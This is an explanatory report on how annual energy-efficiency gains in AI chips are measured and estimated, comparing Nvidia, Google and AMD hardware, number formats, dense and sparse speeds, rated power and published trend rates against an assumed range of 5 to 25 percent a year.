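# Annual Energy-Efficiency Gains in AI Chips: What a Rate of 5 to 25 Percent a Year Rests On

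## What an annual efficiency gain means and why the rate matters

An annual energy-efficiency gain is the percentage increase, from one year to the next, in how much computation chips do per unit of energy. Forecasters of AI's electricity use need this figure because the total depends on both how much computation people want and how much energy each unit of it takes. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, about twice the 485 TWh of 2025, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple. Any such projection includes an assumption about efficiency, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. The rates forecasters assume include those between 5 and 25 percent a year, but this range was not measured.

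### Accelerators, operations and joules

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding many numbers in parallel. The research group Epoch AI lists Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of these it does per second, written FLOP/s.

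Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate of using energy, is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts, roughly what a current accelerator draws at full load, uses 1,000 joules every second. Energy efficiency is computation per unit of energy, measured in FLOP per joule. Engineers more often write it as FLOP/s per watt, which is the same quantity because the seconds cancel.

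Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and a power of up to 700 watts for the SXM version. An asterisk marks the speed as a figure "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic because some values are zero. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a specification table for the university's own cluster. Dividing 989.5 trillion FLOP/s by 700 watts gives 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, which Epoch AI also reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). A reader who missed the asterisk would calculate 2.8 trillion and, when comparing the H100 with an older chip that lacks the feature, would overstate its relative efficiency in ordinary computation by a factor of two.

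The 700 watts is the chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the maker's figure for the heat that the cooling must remove. Analysts commonly use it to approximate the chip's power draw, because the electricity a chip consumes ends up as heat. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) notes that peak power is often above the TDP and average power below it, and that chip designers apply different safety margins when setting the TDP.

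A chip's speed also depends on the number format, or precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each value. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits mean smaller arithmetic circuits and less data to move, so each operation uses less energy. *FPnew* (2020) presents an arithmetic unit that handles several formats, and reports silicon measurements in which an operation used roughly half the energy of the same operation in the next wider format. Similarly, NVIDIA lists exactly twice as many operations per second for FP8 as for FP16 on the H100, under the same 700-watt limit.

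One chip therefore has several efficiencies, and a trend across chips depends on which one the analyst picks. A fixed-format rate compares all chips in the same number format, while a best-format rate uses the lowest-precision format each chip supports and so counts the move from 16 bits to 8 or 4 as an efficiency gain.

Efficiency gains can come from a chip's process node or its architecture. A process node is a generation of manufacturing, such as 5 nm or 3 nm, with smaller or better transistors than the last. Architecture is how a chip's transistors are arranged and used, including its arithmetic units, instructions, memory and number formats. The H100, for example, uses Nvidia's Hopper architecture and is made on 4N, a node from the Taiwanese company TSMC. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designers such as Nvidia and AMD spend a year or longer producing files that describe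 a chip's physical layout, then hand them to a fabrication plant. Because design and manufacturing are separate, a company can release a new architecture on an old node or move an existing design to a new node.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

Suppose a chip has efficiency E1 and a later chip has efficiency E2. The annual rate r is the constant yearly rise that, compounded over the years between them, turns E1 into E2:

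r = (E2/E1)^(1/years) − 1

EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), applies this to Nvidia's B200, which it puts at about 62 percent more efficient than the H100. The two chips began shipping about two years apart, so the ratio is 1.62, its square root is 1.27, and the annual rate is 27 percent. Halving 62 would give 31 percent, which is too high, because the second year's gain builds on the first year's. (EPRI's own inputs, 127 percent more FLOP/s at 1,000 watts instead of 700, give a total nearer 59 percent and a rate of 26 percent. The difference is small here, but over longer periods a percentage point adds up.)

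The annual rate depends on the time between chips as well as the total gain. By EPRI's figures, Google's TPU v6 is 67 percent more efficient than the TPU v5e, a total gain similar to the B200's over the H100. But the two TPUs are only 13 months apart, so the same formula gives about 61 percent a year.

Analysts often quote a doubling time instead of a rate. It follows from asking how many years of growth at rate r multiply efficiency by two:

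doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A third way to write the same growth is in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, the base-10 logarithm of 1 + r. Epoch AI's 2023 study reports efficiency growth as a doubling every 3.0 years and as 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, which both convert to 26 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth in chip performance per dollar as 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which also agree.

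Such figures do not always agree. In its overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI writes that leading chips have become roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, "doubling in efficiency approximately every 2.7 years". But a rate of 40 percent means a doubling every 2.1 years, and a doubling every 2.7 years means a rate of 29 percent. The error is probably in the 2.7, since the 2024 page pairs 40 percent with a doubling every two years, which is consistent. However, the overview's next example fits the slower rate better. The B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32 percent a year. After ten years, a forecast based on the 40 percent rate would be about 2.2 times as high as one based on the 2.7-year doubling time.

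A rise in efficiency is also easy to confuse with a fall in energy per operation. If energy per operation falls by 25 percent in a year, each operation needs 0.75 of the energy it needed before. A joule is then enough for 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as many operations, so efficiency has risen by 33 percent. In general, a yearly fall of d corresponds to a yearly rise of d/(1 − d). Conversely, a 25 percent rise in efficiency is only a 20 percent fall in energy per operation. The difference is small at low rates, where a 5 percent fall in energy is a 5.3 percent rise in efficiency, but it grows quickly at higher rates.

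A forecast of "25 percent annual improvement" is therefore ambiguous. Computation per joule grows by a factor of 3.05 in five years if efficiency rises 25 percent a year, but by 4.21 if energy use per computation falls 25 percent a year.

Some papers report the trend as a fall in energy per operation rather than a rise in efficiency. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used by computation to work out when it becomes cheaper to regenerate an AI-made image than to store it. Dividing rated power by speed for Nvidia's data-centre chips, it finds that the energy per trillion FLOP in FP16 falls by about 31 percent a year, reaching 0.44 joules for the B200. This is equivalent to a 45 percent annual rise in efficiency. At each chip's lowest supported precision, the energy falls by roughly 42 percent a year, which is a best-format rate of 72 percent.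 Someone who mistook the 31 percent fall for an efficiency gain would expect chips to be 15 times as efficient after ten years, while the measured trend implies 41 times.

The table converts five annual rates into the other forms.

| Annual rate | Doubling time | Yearly fall in energy per operation | Efficiency after 5 years | Efficiency after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 years | 4.8% | 1.28 times | 1.63 times |
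| 10% | 7.3 years | 9.1% | 1.61 times | 2.59 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 13.0% | 2.01 times | 4.05 times |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 20.0% | 3.05 times | 9.31 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 28.6% | 5.38 times | 28.9 times |

### How the rate changes a forecast

Electricity use is the amount of computation multiplied by the energy per operation. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, put the relation in this form when they added AI computing to a long-run model of energy and the economy:

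E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

Here E is electricity, S is computation in FLOP and γ is joules per FLOP, which in their model also covers cooling and other overheads. (Their case of slow improvement works out at about 11 percent a year, inside the range of 5 to 25 percent.)

If a fixed amount of computation needs 100 TWh a year today and always runs on chips of the current year's average efficiency, it will need 78 TWh a year after five years of 5 percent annual gains, or 33 TWh after five years of 25 percent gains. Two forecasts that differ only in this rate therefore differ by a factor of 2.4. The IEA projects that data-centre electricity use will grow by a smaller factor from 2025 to 2030. After ten years, the same computation will need 61 TWh at the lower rate and 11 TWh at the higher one, a 5.7-fold difference.

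Computation is in fact growing, but these ratios stay the same as long as both forecasters assume the same growth. EPRI's model of the power needed to train the largest AI models divides the yearly growth in training computation by the growth in the length of training runs and by the growth in efficiency. If computation grows fourfold a year, runs get 26 percent longer and chips become 40 percent more efficient, the power needed grows 2.27-fold a year. With an efficiency gain of 25 percent instead, it grows 2.5-fold, and with 5 percent, 3.0-fold. After five years, the forecast at 5 percent is still 2.4 times the one at 25 percent, but both are much larger than they would be with fixed computation, so the absolute gap between them is larger too.

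The harder objection to holding computation fixed is that efficiency may itself change how much computation people do. EPRI warns that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up growth in computing instead of slowing growth in power use, especially if power supply limits training. Recent history supports this warning to some extent. The IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, through better software as well as better hardware, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The comparison above therefore shows the effect of the assumed rate but does not predict how much electricity better chips will save.

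For an operator who cannot get more power, the same rates determine how much more computation a site can do. Five years at 25 percent would let it do about three times as much as it does now, and five years at 5 percent only about 1.3 times as much. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), performance per watt now ranks above performance per unit of total cost because electricity for new data centres is hard to secure.

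### Why the assumed rates look low

Most published trends for new accelerators lie above the range of 5 to 25 percent. In a fixed format, Epoch AI found 26 percent a year in its 2023 study and 40 percent for leading chips in 2024, and *Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025) found 49 percent. The top of the range is consistent with Epoch AI's 26 percent figure, which has an uncertainty interval of about 23 to 29 percent. Rates of 5 to 10 percent are harder to reconcile with the published trends, because efficiency would take 7 to 14 years to double instead of three years or less.

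Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The measure may differ, because a fixed-format rate leaves out gains that a best-format rate includes, and rated power is not the power a chip draws on real work. The sample may also differ, since a handful of leading chips can improve faster than accelerators as a whole. A forecaster may expect gains from smaller transistors to weaken while gains from better architecture continue, or the reverse. The system boundary may differ too. A data centre's electricity use depends on its installed base, meaning all the chips in operation, old and new; on its utilisation, the share of their maximum computing rate that it uses on average; and on its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy of the site divided by the energy of its computing equipment. None of these has to improve as fast as the newest chip. Finally, the time horizon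 may differ, and a rate that held for the past ten years may be a poor guide to the next twenty-five.

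## Choosing a measure: number formats, rated power and real workloads

Comparing Nvidia's H100 of 2022 with its B200 of 2024 can give an annual efficiency gain of 21 percent or 400 percent, depending on what the analyst counts as output and as power. Output can mean operations in a particular number format, with or without those the chip skips, or useful results such as text. Speed and power can each come from a datasheet or a measurement.

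### Nvidia's chips from the V100 to Rubin

The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2017. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the brackets give trillions of operations per joule, which is speed divided by rated power. All speeds are dense, meaning they exclude the extra speed a chip can gain by skipping multiplications by zero.

| Chip | Release | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
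|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (SXM2) | June 2017 | 300 W | 125 (0.42) | – | – |
| A100 (SXM) | May 2020 | 400 W | 312 (0.78) | 624 (1.56), integer | 1,248 (3.12), integer |
| H100 (SXM) | September 2022 | 700 W | 990 (1.41) | 1,979 (2.83) | – |
| B200 (HGX) | late 2024 | 1,000 W | 2,250 (2.25) | 4,500 (4.50) | 9,000 (9.00) |
| B200 (GB200) | late 2024 | 1,200 W | 2,500 (2.08) | 5,000 (4.17) | 10,000 (8.33) |
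| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | August 2025 | 1,400 W | 2,500 (1.79) | 5,000 (3.57) | 15,000 (10.7) |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 1,800 W (assumed) | 4,000 (2.22) | 17,500 (9.72) | 35,000 (19.4) |

The figures for the V100 and B200 come from Nvidia's datasheets (NVIDIA, 2019; NVIDIA, 2026, respectively). The B200 has two rows because Nvidia sells it both for eight-chip servers, as the HGX B200, and for liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, as part of the GB200. Blackwell Ultra is a revised B200 with the same transistor count and manufacturing process. Its 4-bit speed comes from NVIDIA, its 8-bit speed and power from the news site Wccftech, and its 16-bit speed from Epoch AI. Most release dates also come from Epoch AI, but the B200's is when it first shipped, according to EPRI.

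Rubin's row is the least certain because NVIDIA calls the specifications in its June 2026 datasheet preliminary and gives no rated power. NVIDIA assumed the 1,800 watts for each chip when it projected the performance of one Rubin system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* also gives guidance of roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

### Fixed and best number formats

The bracketed figures become annual rates when compounded over the time between chips. The B200 figures are for the HGX version. The last two columns compare each chip in its lowest-precision format, first with integer formats included and then with floating-point formats only.

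| Step | Years | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Best format | Best floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.9 | 24% | – | – | 100% | 24% |
| A100 to H100 | 2.4 | 29% | 29% | – | −4% | 73% |
| H100 to B200 | 2.0 | 26% | 26% | – | 78% | 78% |
| B200 to Rubin | about 2 | −1% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Up to 2024 the 16-bit rate hardly changed from one generation to the next. Then it fell to about zero. Rubin does 78 percent more 16-bit operations per second than the HGX B200, but at 80 percent more power. Compared with the GB200 version, which like Rubin goes into racks of 72, its 16-bit efficiency is 7 percent higher, or about 3 percent a year. Blackwell Ultra is worse than either, since it has the 16-bit speed of the GB200 version and draws 200 watts more. (There is also a Blackwell Ultra for eight-chip servers, which Supermicro lists at 1,100 watts. Even at 2,500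 trillion operations per second it would only match the HGX B200.)

By rated figures, the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's chips has stalled since 2024. Uncertainty about Rubin's power is unlikely to change this, because Rubin would have to draw about 1,100 watts, not 1,800, to have kept up the earlier gain of 26 percent a year.

Over the same two years, 8-bit and 4-bit efficiency more than doubled. From the A100 to Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit arithmetic ran exactly twice as fast as 16-bit, but on Rubin it runs 4.4 times as fast. Nvidia appears to have put most of the improvement into the formats it expects customers to use, so the stall probably reflects a design choice more than a physical limit.

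From the V100 to Rubin, the 16-bit figures give a gain of about 20 percent a year, within the range of 5 to 25 percent, while the best-format figures give about 51 percent. The 16-bit rate suits forecasts for work that will stay in 16 bits, which on estimates from the rival chipmaker AMD includes most training but little inference (the running of finished models). *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, AMD's page on its efficiency goals, puts 16-bit arithmetic at 65 percent of training operations in 2026, down from 93 percent in 2024, and at only 15 percent of inference operations, down from 66 percent. AMD extrapolated the 2026 training share from Epoch AI's data and relied on industry trends and engineering judgement for inference.

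A best-format rate has the opposite weakness, because it treats format changes that can happen only a few times as a trend. The B200 is 3.2 times as efficient as the H100 when each chip uses its best format, but a factor of two comes from halving the bits from 8 to 4, and only two more halvings are possible, down to one bit. Customers also have to adopt the new format before they save any energy. EPRI therefore treats the change of format as a separate, one-time gain. It starts from a 33 percent annual rate and assumes that a switch to 8-bit training doubles efficiency once over five years, which raises the annual rate to 52 percent. It also warns that efficiency may not fully double in practice, since lower precision could make training less effective or reduce hardware utilization.

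A number format is defined by its type, integer or floating-point, as well as its number of bits. The A100 had 4-bit arithmetic in 2020, but only for integers, and Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists no 4-bit format, which is why one best-format rate in the table is negative. Nvidia has since cut 8-bit integer throughput too, from 4,500 trillion dense operations per second on the HGX B200 to a listed 250 trillion on Rubin. Efficiency in that format has fallen by a factor of about 32, while 8-bit floating-point efficiency has doubled.

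### Dense and sparse speeds

A chip reaches its sparse speed only on neural networks whose zero weights fall in a regular pattern, which NVIDIA calls structured sparsity. Sparse speeds suit a forecast only if developers have adapted their models to that pattern, so dense speeds are the safer choice for AI computing in general.

Most errors come from mixing sparse and dense figures. When Nvidia launched Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported that it had 5 times Blackwell's 4-bit speed for inference and 3.5 times for training. Nvidia lists Rubin at a sparse 50 quadrillion operations per second for inference and a dense 35 quadrillion for training. Dividing each by the dense 10 quadrillion of the GB200, a Blackwell chip, gives the 5 and the 3.5. With sparse figures for both chips, the inference gain is 2.5 times.

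Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* also appears to mix dense and sparse speeds. It lists 16-bit speeds of 2.25 quadrillion operations a second for the B200 and 5 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra. At the listed powers of 1,200 and 1,400 watts, that works out to a 90 percent gain in efficiency. With dense speeds for both chips, efficiency falls by 14 percent.

Dense speed is half of sparse speed on chips up to the B200. On later chips, this no longer holds for 4-bit arithmetic: dense speed is 75 percent of sparse speed on Blackwell Ultra and 70 percent on Rubin. The choice between dense and sparse figures can therefore reverse a trend. From the GB200 version of the B200 to Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit efficiency rose 29 percent when measured by dense speed but fell 14 percent when measured by sparse speed.

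### Peak speed and rated power

A datasheet speed is a peak, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough to keep all its arithmetic units busy. Makers publish peak speeds for nearly every chip, so these figures suit comparisons across many chips and years. EPRI also considers them the right basis for large training runs, because developers optimise those runs heavily. AMD uses what it calls maximum achievable FLOPs, the highest speeds its own engineers measured. This measure excludes peaks that no program can reach, but outsiders have to trust AMD's tests.

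Rated power is just as widely available and can mislead more. NVIDIA lists the same 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 as a 400-watt SXM module and as a 250-watt plug-in card. These figures make the card 60 percent more efficient, but it probably can't sustain the peak speed at 250 watts. For the H100, NVIDIA lists a lower speed for the card than for the module, 757 trillion operations per second without sparsity at up to 350 watts. Chips generally use less energy per operation when they run more slowly, and the card's figures work out to 2.16 trillion operations per joule, about 50 percent more than the SXM module. That is only 4 percent below the B200 module, so an analyst who compared the two would find almost no progress in two years.

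The chip's rating also excludes the power used by the rest of the server and the site. The DGX B200, a server with eight B200s, draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts according to NVIDIA (2026), while the chips' ratings add up to 8 kilowatts. For Rubin, NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip. If this extra power stays in proportion to the chips' power, including it lowers the efficiency figures without changing their annual rate of gain. For the B200, efficiency falls from 2.25 trillion operations per joule for the chip to 1.26 trillion for the server.

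Measuring power during real work avoids having to interpret a chip's rated power, but the measurements have their own errors. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) read the power sensors of Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips every 50 milliseconds while the chips answered questions, then added up the readings to get the energy per answer. They note that these software readings can be off by 10 to 15 percent. An error of that size matters little over many generations, but over a single two-year step, a 15 percent error in one of the two measurements would turn a true rate of 26 percent a year into anything from 18 to 35 percent.

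### The steps from H100 to B200 and from TPU v5e to v6

Nvidia's datasheets support an efficiency gain of 59 percent from the H100 to the B200, not the 62 percent that EPRI reports. The B200's rated power is 1.43 times the H100's, and EPRI may have rounded this to 1.4, which would give 62 percent.

This discrepancy is smaller than the effect of other choices an analyst might make without noticing. The GB200 version of the B200 is only 47 percent more efficient than the H100, or 21 percent a year. The choice of dates makes a larger difference. EPRI counts two years between first shipments, from late 2022 to late 2024. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022 but the B200 to March 2024, months before it shipped. With 18 months between the chips, the same 59 percent gain becomes 37 percent a year. The effect shrinks over longer periods, but both chips should still be dated by the same kind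 of event.

Dates matter even more for Google's TPU v6. Its 67 percent gain over the TPU v5e works out to about 61 percent a year when measured between the dates the two chips became generally available to customers. Using Epoch AI's dates, August 2023 and May 2024, which are less than nine months apart, the same gain would be 106 percent a year.

EPRI also gives no number format or definition of power with the 67 percent figure, so it is unclear what the figure measures. Epoch AI lists 16-bit speeds of about 200 trillion operations per second for the v5e and 920 trillion for the v6. If the gain refers to those speeds, power per chip must have risen about 2.8-fold. Google also released the v5p between the two, in December 2023. It was more than twice as fast as the v5e, and the 67 percent figure does not measure the v6's gain over it. One pair of chips from one product line is weak evidence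 for a yearly rate.

### Tokens per joule

An operator who sells a language model's output cares more about the amount of text produced than the number of operations performed. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens per joule measures how many the machine generates per unit of energy. Makers often quote tokens per second per megawatt; one million tokens per second per megawatt equals one token per joule. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that Nvidia told the Hot Chips conference in 2026 that tokens per watt now matter more than raw FLOP/s.

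The largest efficiency claims use this unit. Nvidia advertises the GB200 rack as 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The footnote describes a projection in which one liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips replaces 65 air-cooled racks of H100 servers. Both run a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each request contains 32,768 tokens, and the system must start answering within five seconds and then produce a token every 50 milliseconds. Under these conditions, Nvidia expects 3.5 tokens per second from each H100 and 116 from each chip in the new rack.

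At rated power, that is 0.005 tokens per joule for the H100 and 0.097 for the new chip, a ratio of 19. The rest of the claimed factor of 25 presumably comes from the other equipment and the cooling. Peak 4-bit speed explains only a factor of about 3. Most of the gain comes from connecting 72 chips closely enough to work as one. The H100s have fast links only within groups of eight and exchange data between servers over a slower network. The claim may well be right for this task, but the time limits favor the new rack over the old servers. With looser limits, an H100 could probably serve more users at once, and the ratio would be smaller.

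Nvidia claims a factor of 12 for the same chip in an eight-chip, air-cooled server, in a similar test. It also projects that this server will train a large model three times as fast as an H100 server. The table lists these results for the H100-to-B200 step.

| What the analyst compares | Total gain | Annual rate over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per watt, GB200 version | 1.47 times | 21% |
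| Peak 16-bit speed per watt, HGX version | 1.59 times | 26% |
| Projected training speed per watt of chip power, HGX version | 2.1 times | 45% |
| Peak speed per watt in each chip's best format, HGX version | 3.2 times | 78% |
| Projected energy for one inference task, HGX version | 12 times | 246% |
| Projected energy for one inference task, GB200 rack | 25 times | 400% |

EPRI rejects the figure of 25 as a guide to large training runs. Nvidia's own projection for training supports this, since it is far closer to the peak-speed comparison than to the inference claims. The figures of 12 and 25 are useful to someone who plans to run a very large model at that speed on that equipment, but they would be badly wrong as an annual rate for all AI chips.

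For Rubin, NVIDIA claims up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack, in a test with the Kimi K2 Thinking model. Dense 4-bit efficiency rises by a factor of only 2.3 between the two. The gain depends on how quickly each user receives text, and "up to" refers to the speed at which the gain is largest. A second tenfold claim, for eight-chip servers, compares Rubin using sparse arithmetic with the B200 using dense arithmetic, according to a footnote. Multiplying the 25-fold and tenfold claims to get a 250-fold gain since the H100 would be a mistake, because they use different models and different speeds per user.

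Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second, is one physical limit on tokens per joule, because generating a token requires reading much of the model from memory. It has grown more slowly than low-precision arithmetic throughput. Dividing bandwidth by rated power gives 3.0 gigabytes per joule for the V100, 5.1 for the later A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, 4.8 for the H100 and 7.7 for the HGX B200. Rubin reaches 12.2 with the bandwidth in Nvidia's June datasheet, or 10.7 with the lower figure on the company's current product page. Bandwidth per joule has therefore grown by about 15 percent a year since 2017. This is one of the better arguments for a rate between 5 and 25 percent, but it applies only to inference limited by memory bandwidth and assumes a fixed number format. Halving the bits per value doubles the number of values the same bandwidth delivers.

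Tokens are also an imperfect unit of usefulness, since a small model can produce many tokens with little energy and still give wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured correct answers instead, for models small enough to run on a personal computer. They divided accuracy by average power to get accuracy per watt, and by energy per question to get accuracy per joule. From 2023 to 2025, better hardware raised accuracy per watt 1.7-fold, or 30 percent a year, and accuracy per joule 5.9-fold, or 143 percent a year.

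Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule differ because accuracy, unlike FLOP/s, contains no unit of time. A chip that answers in half the time at the same power uses half the energy, but its accuracy per watt is unchanged. Of the two measures, accuracy per joule is therefore the right one for forecasting electricity use. Improvements in the models themselves contributed a factor of 3.1 to the combined 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule, so a forecaster who uses the combined figure and adds better models separately would count them twice. The researchers ran one question at a time, whereas data centres process many together.

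In MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, participants run a standard AI task that must reach a set accuracy, and they meter the whole system's electricity use while it runs. This measures the work the machine did and the power it drew, which no datasheet comparison does. But tasks change as AI develops, and participants choose which machines to enter, so a long series on one unchanged task is harder to build than one from datasheets.

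### AMD's goal for whole racks

AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires an average gain of 65 percent a year. In 2026 AMD announced an estimated fourfold gain, more than the roughly threefold gain it had planned by then. Quadrupling in two years is a gain of 100 percent a year, so AMD needs about 50 percent a year through 2030 to reach its target.

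AMD's definition of performance combines arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of links between chips. Their weights are 70, 10 and 20 percent for training, and 35, 50 and 15 percent for inference. AMD averages the training and inference results equally and divides by the power of the rack, including internal fans and pumps but not cooling outside the rack. AMD revised the weights in 2026, after setting the goal.

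Much of this is estimated. AMD measured the arithmetic speeds of the 2024 and 2025 chips itself, but the bandwidths are datasheet peaks, and the power figures come from specification sheets or, where these are lacking, from engineers' judgement. The 2025 rack achieved a 1.7-fold gain, below the planned 1.9. The jump to 4.0 depends on the MI455X. In August 2026 AMD didn't yet have complete performance measurements for that chip, so it modelled some of them. AMD expects the final result to be within 5 percent of the estimate.

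The index also rises as customers move to lower precision, which AMD assumes they will. If a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, AMD's assumed change of formats from 2024 to 2026 would raise average arithmetic speed on the same hardware by 75 percent for inference and 18 percent for training. With AMD's weights, that change alone would raise the whole index by about 19 percent. The 65 percent figure is therefore closer to a best-format rate than to a fixed-format one.

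AMD reports that it beat its previous goal, which was a 30-fold efficiency gain from 2020 to 2025 for servers with four accelerators. It reports a 38-fold gain, or 107 percent a year. Starting from 2020 raises that rate, because efficiency rose 3.9-fold in the first year. From 2021 to 2025 the rate was 77 percent a year.

AMD's comparison with the rest of the industry may be more useful to a forecaster than the goal itself. AMD estimates that its 20-fold target is almost three times the industry trend from 2018 to 2025. If that refers to the total gain over six years, the industry trend is about sevenfold, or 37 to 38 percent a year. This is consistent with the 2026 announcement, in which AMD says its fourfold gain is more than double the historical trend for the same two years.

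## Fitting a yearly rate to chip data

A rate calculated from two chips depends on which two the analyst picks, so most published rates are based on many chips. For AI accelerators, these rates still range from 26 to 49 percent a year. Much of the spread comes from a jump in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits for matrix arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs and 16-bit efficiency rose more than fivefold in one generation. Estimates that span this jump are mostly 40 percent or more, and the others are mostly below 30.

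### From datasheets to an annual rate

The first step is to list chips with their release dates, their speeds in one number format and their rated power. Many analysts start from Epoch AI's public dataset, which covers over 180 accelerators, with specifications mainly from datasheets. It includes chips that developers used to train notable AI models and others clearly made for machine learning. It probably underrepresents designs that found few customers.

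The table lists eight chips as a small example. The figures for the P100, V100 and TPU v3 come from Coroamă and colleagues, and the rest are the 16-bit figures from the datasheet comparison above. Dates given only as "late 2024" and "the second half of 2026" are entered as October of those years, and Rubin's efficiency is based on an assumed power draw of 1,800 watts.

| Chip | Date | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Natural logarithm |
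|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | June 2016 | 0.075 | −2.593 |
| V100 | June 2017 | 0.417 | −0.875 |
| TPU v3 | May 2018 | 0.470 | −0.756 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 0.780 | −0.248 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 1.414 | 0.346 |
| B200 (HGX) | October 2024 | 2.250 | 0.811 |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 1.786 | 0.580 |
| Rubin | October 2026 | 2.222 | 0.799 |

The second step is to take logarithms. If efficiency rises by the same percentage every year, its graph curves upward, but the graph of its logarithm is a straight line:

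ln(efficiency) = a + b × t

Here t is the release date in years and b is the slope. Fitting a straight line to the raw efficiencies instead would mean assuming that chips gain the same number of operations per joule every year, and the newest chips would dominate the fit.

The third step, linear regression, finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With t̄ and ȳ as the average date and the average logarithm, the slope is

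b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

and the annual rate is r = e^b − 1. For the five chips from the V100 to the B200, b is 0.237 and e^0.237 is 1.27, so the rate is 27 percent a year. It is easy to read the slope itself as the rate, which would give 24 percent here. With base-10 logarithms the slope is 0.103, and the rate is 10^0.103 − 1, which is again 27 percent.

The last step is to calculate an interval for the yearly rate. The textbook formula uses the scatter of the points around the line, and for these five chips it gives a 90 percent interval of 25 to 29 percent. Epoch AI used bootstrapping in its 2023 study. It drew chips at random from its sample, with repeats allowed, until the new sample was as large as the original, then fitted the line again. It did this 1,000 times and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

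Both kinds of interval treat the chips as independent data points scattered around one steady trend. Chips are not quite independent, because a company often sells one design in several versions, and counting each version separately makes the interval too narrow. Neither interval accounts for how the rate might differ with another number format or set of chips, or for a change in the trend.

### The published rates

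The table gives the main estimates. All the accelerator rates use rated power.

| Source | Sample | Period | Format or test | Annual rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 26% | 23–29% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | GPUs in general | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 29% | – |
| Epoch AI, 2024, with details from EPRI | 9 leading accelerators | from 2016 or 2019 | apparently 16-bit | 40% | 30–60% |
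| Zheng and colleagues | data-centre GPUs | 2016–2024 | 16-bit | 45% | – |
| Coroamă and colleagues | data-centre accelerators, yearly means | 2014–2024 | 16-bit | 49% | – |
| Coroamă and colleagues | general-purpose servers | 2015–2023 | SERT 2 benchmark | 26% | – |

The 26 percent in the first row comes from a 2023 study by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, and other analysts often cite it as "Hobbhahn et al." Their dataset has 47 accelerators that were common in machine-learning experiments, but the efficiency trend uses only 43 of them. The interval for the doubling time is 2.7 to 3.3 years, and the shorter time corresponds to the higher rate, 29 percent.

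The 40 percent figure is less certain. EPRI describes the sample as nine widely used chips "since 2019" in its text, but since 2016 in the graph's caption. The difference could matter a great deal because Nvidia's jump falls between those years.

EPRI suggests that the 40 percent rate is higher because leading chips may improve faster than the rest of the industry. It uses the average of 26 and 40 percent, 33 percent, as its lower forecasting assumption. The intervals of 23 to 29 and 30 to 60 percent do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the 2023 study offers little support for EPRI's explanation, because its machine-learning accelerators improved by 26 percent a year, slightly less than the 29 percent for GPUs in general.

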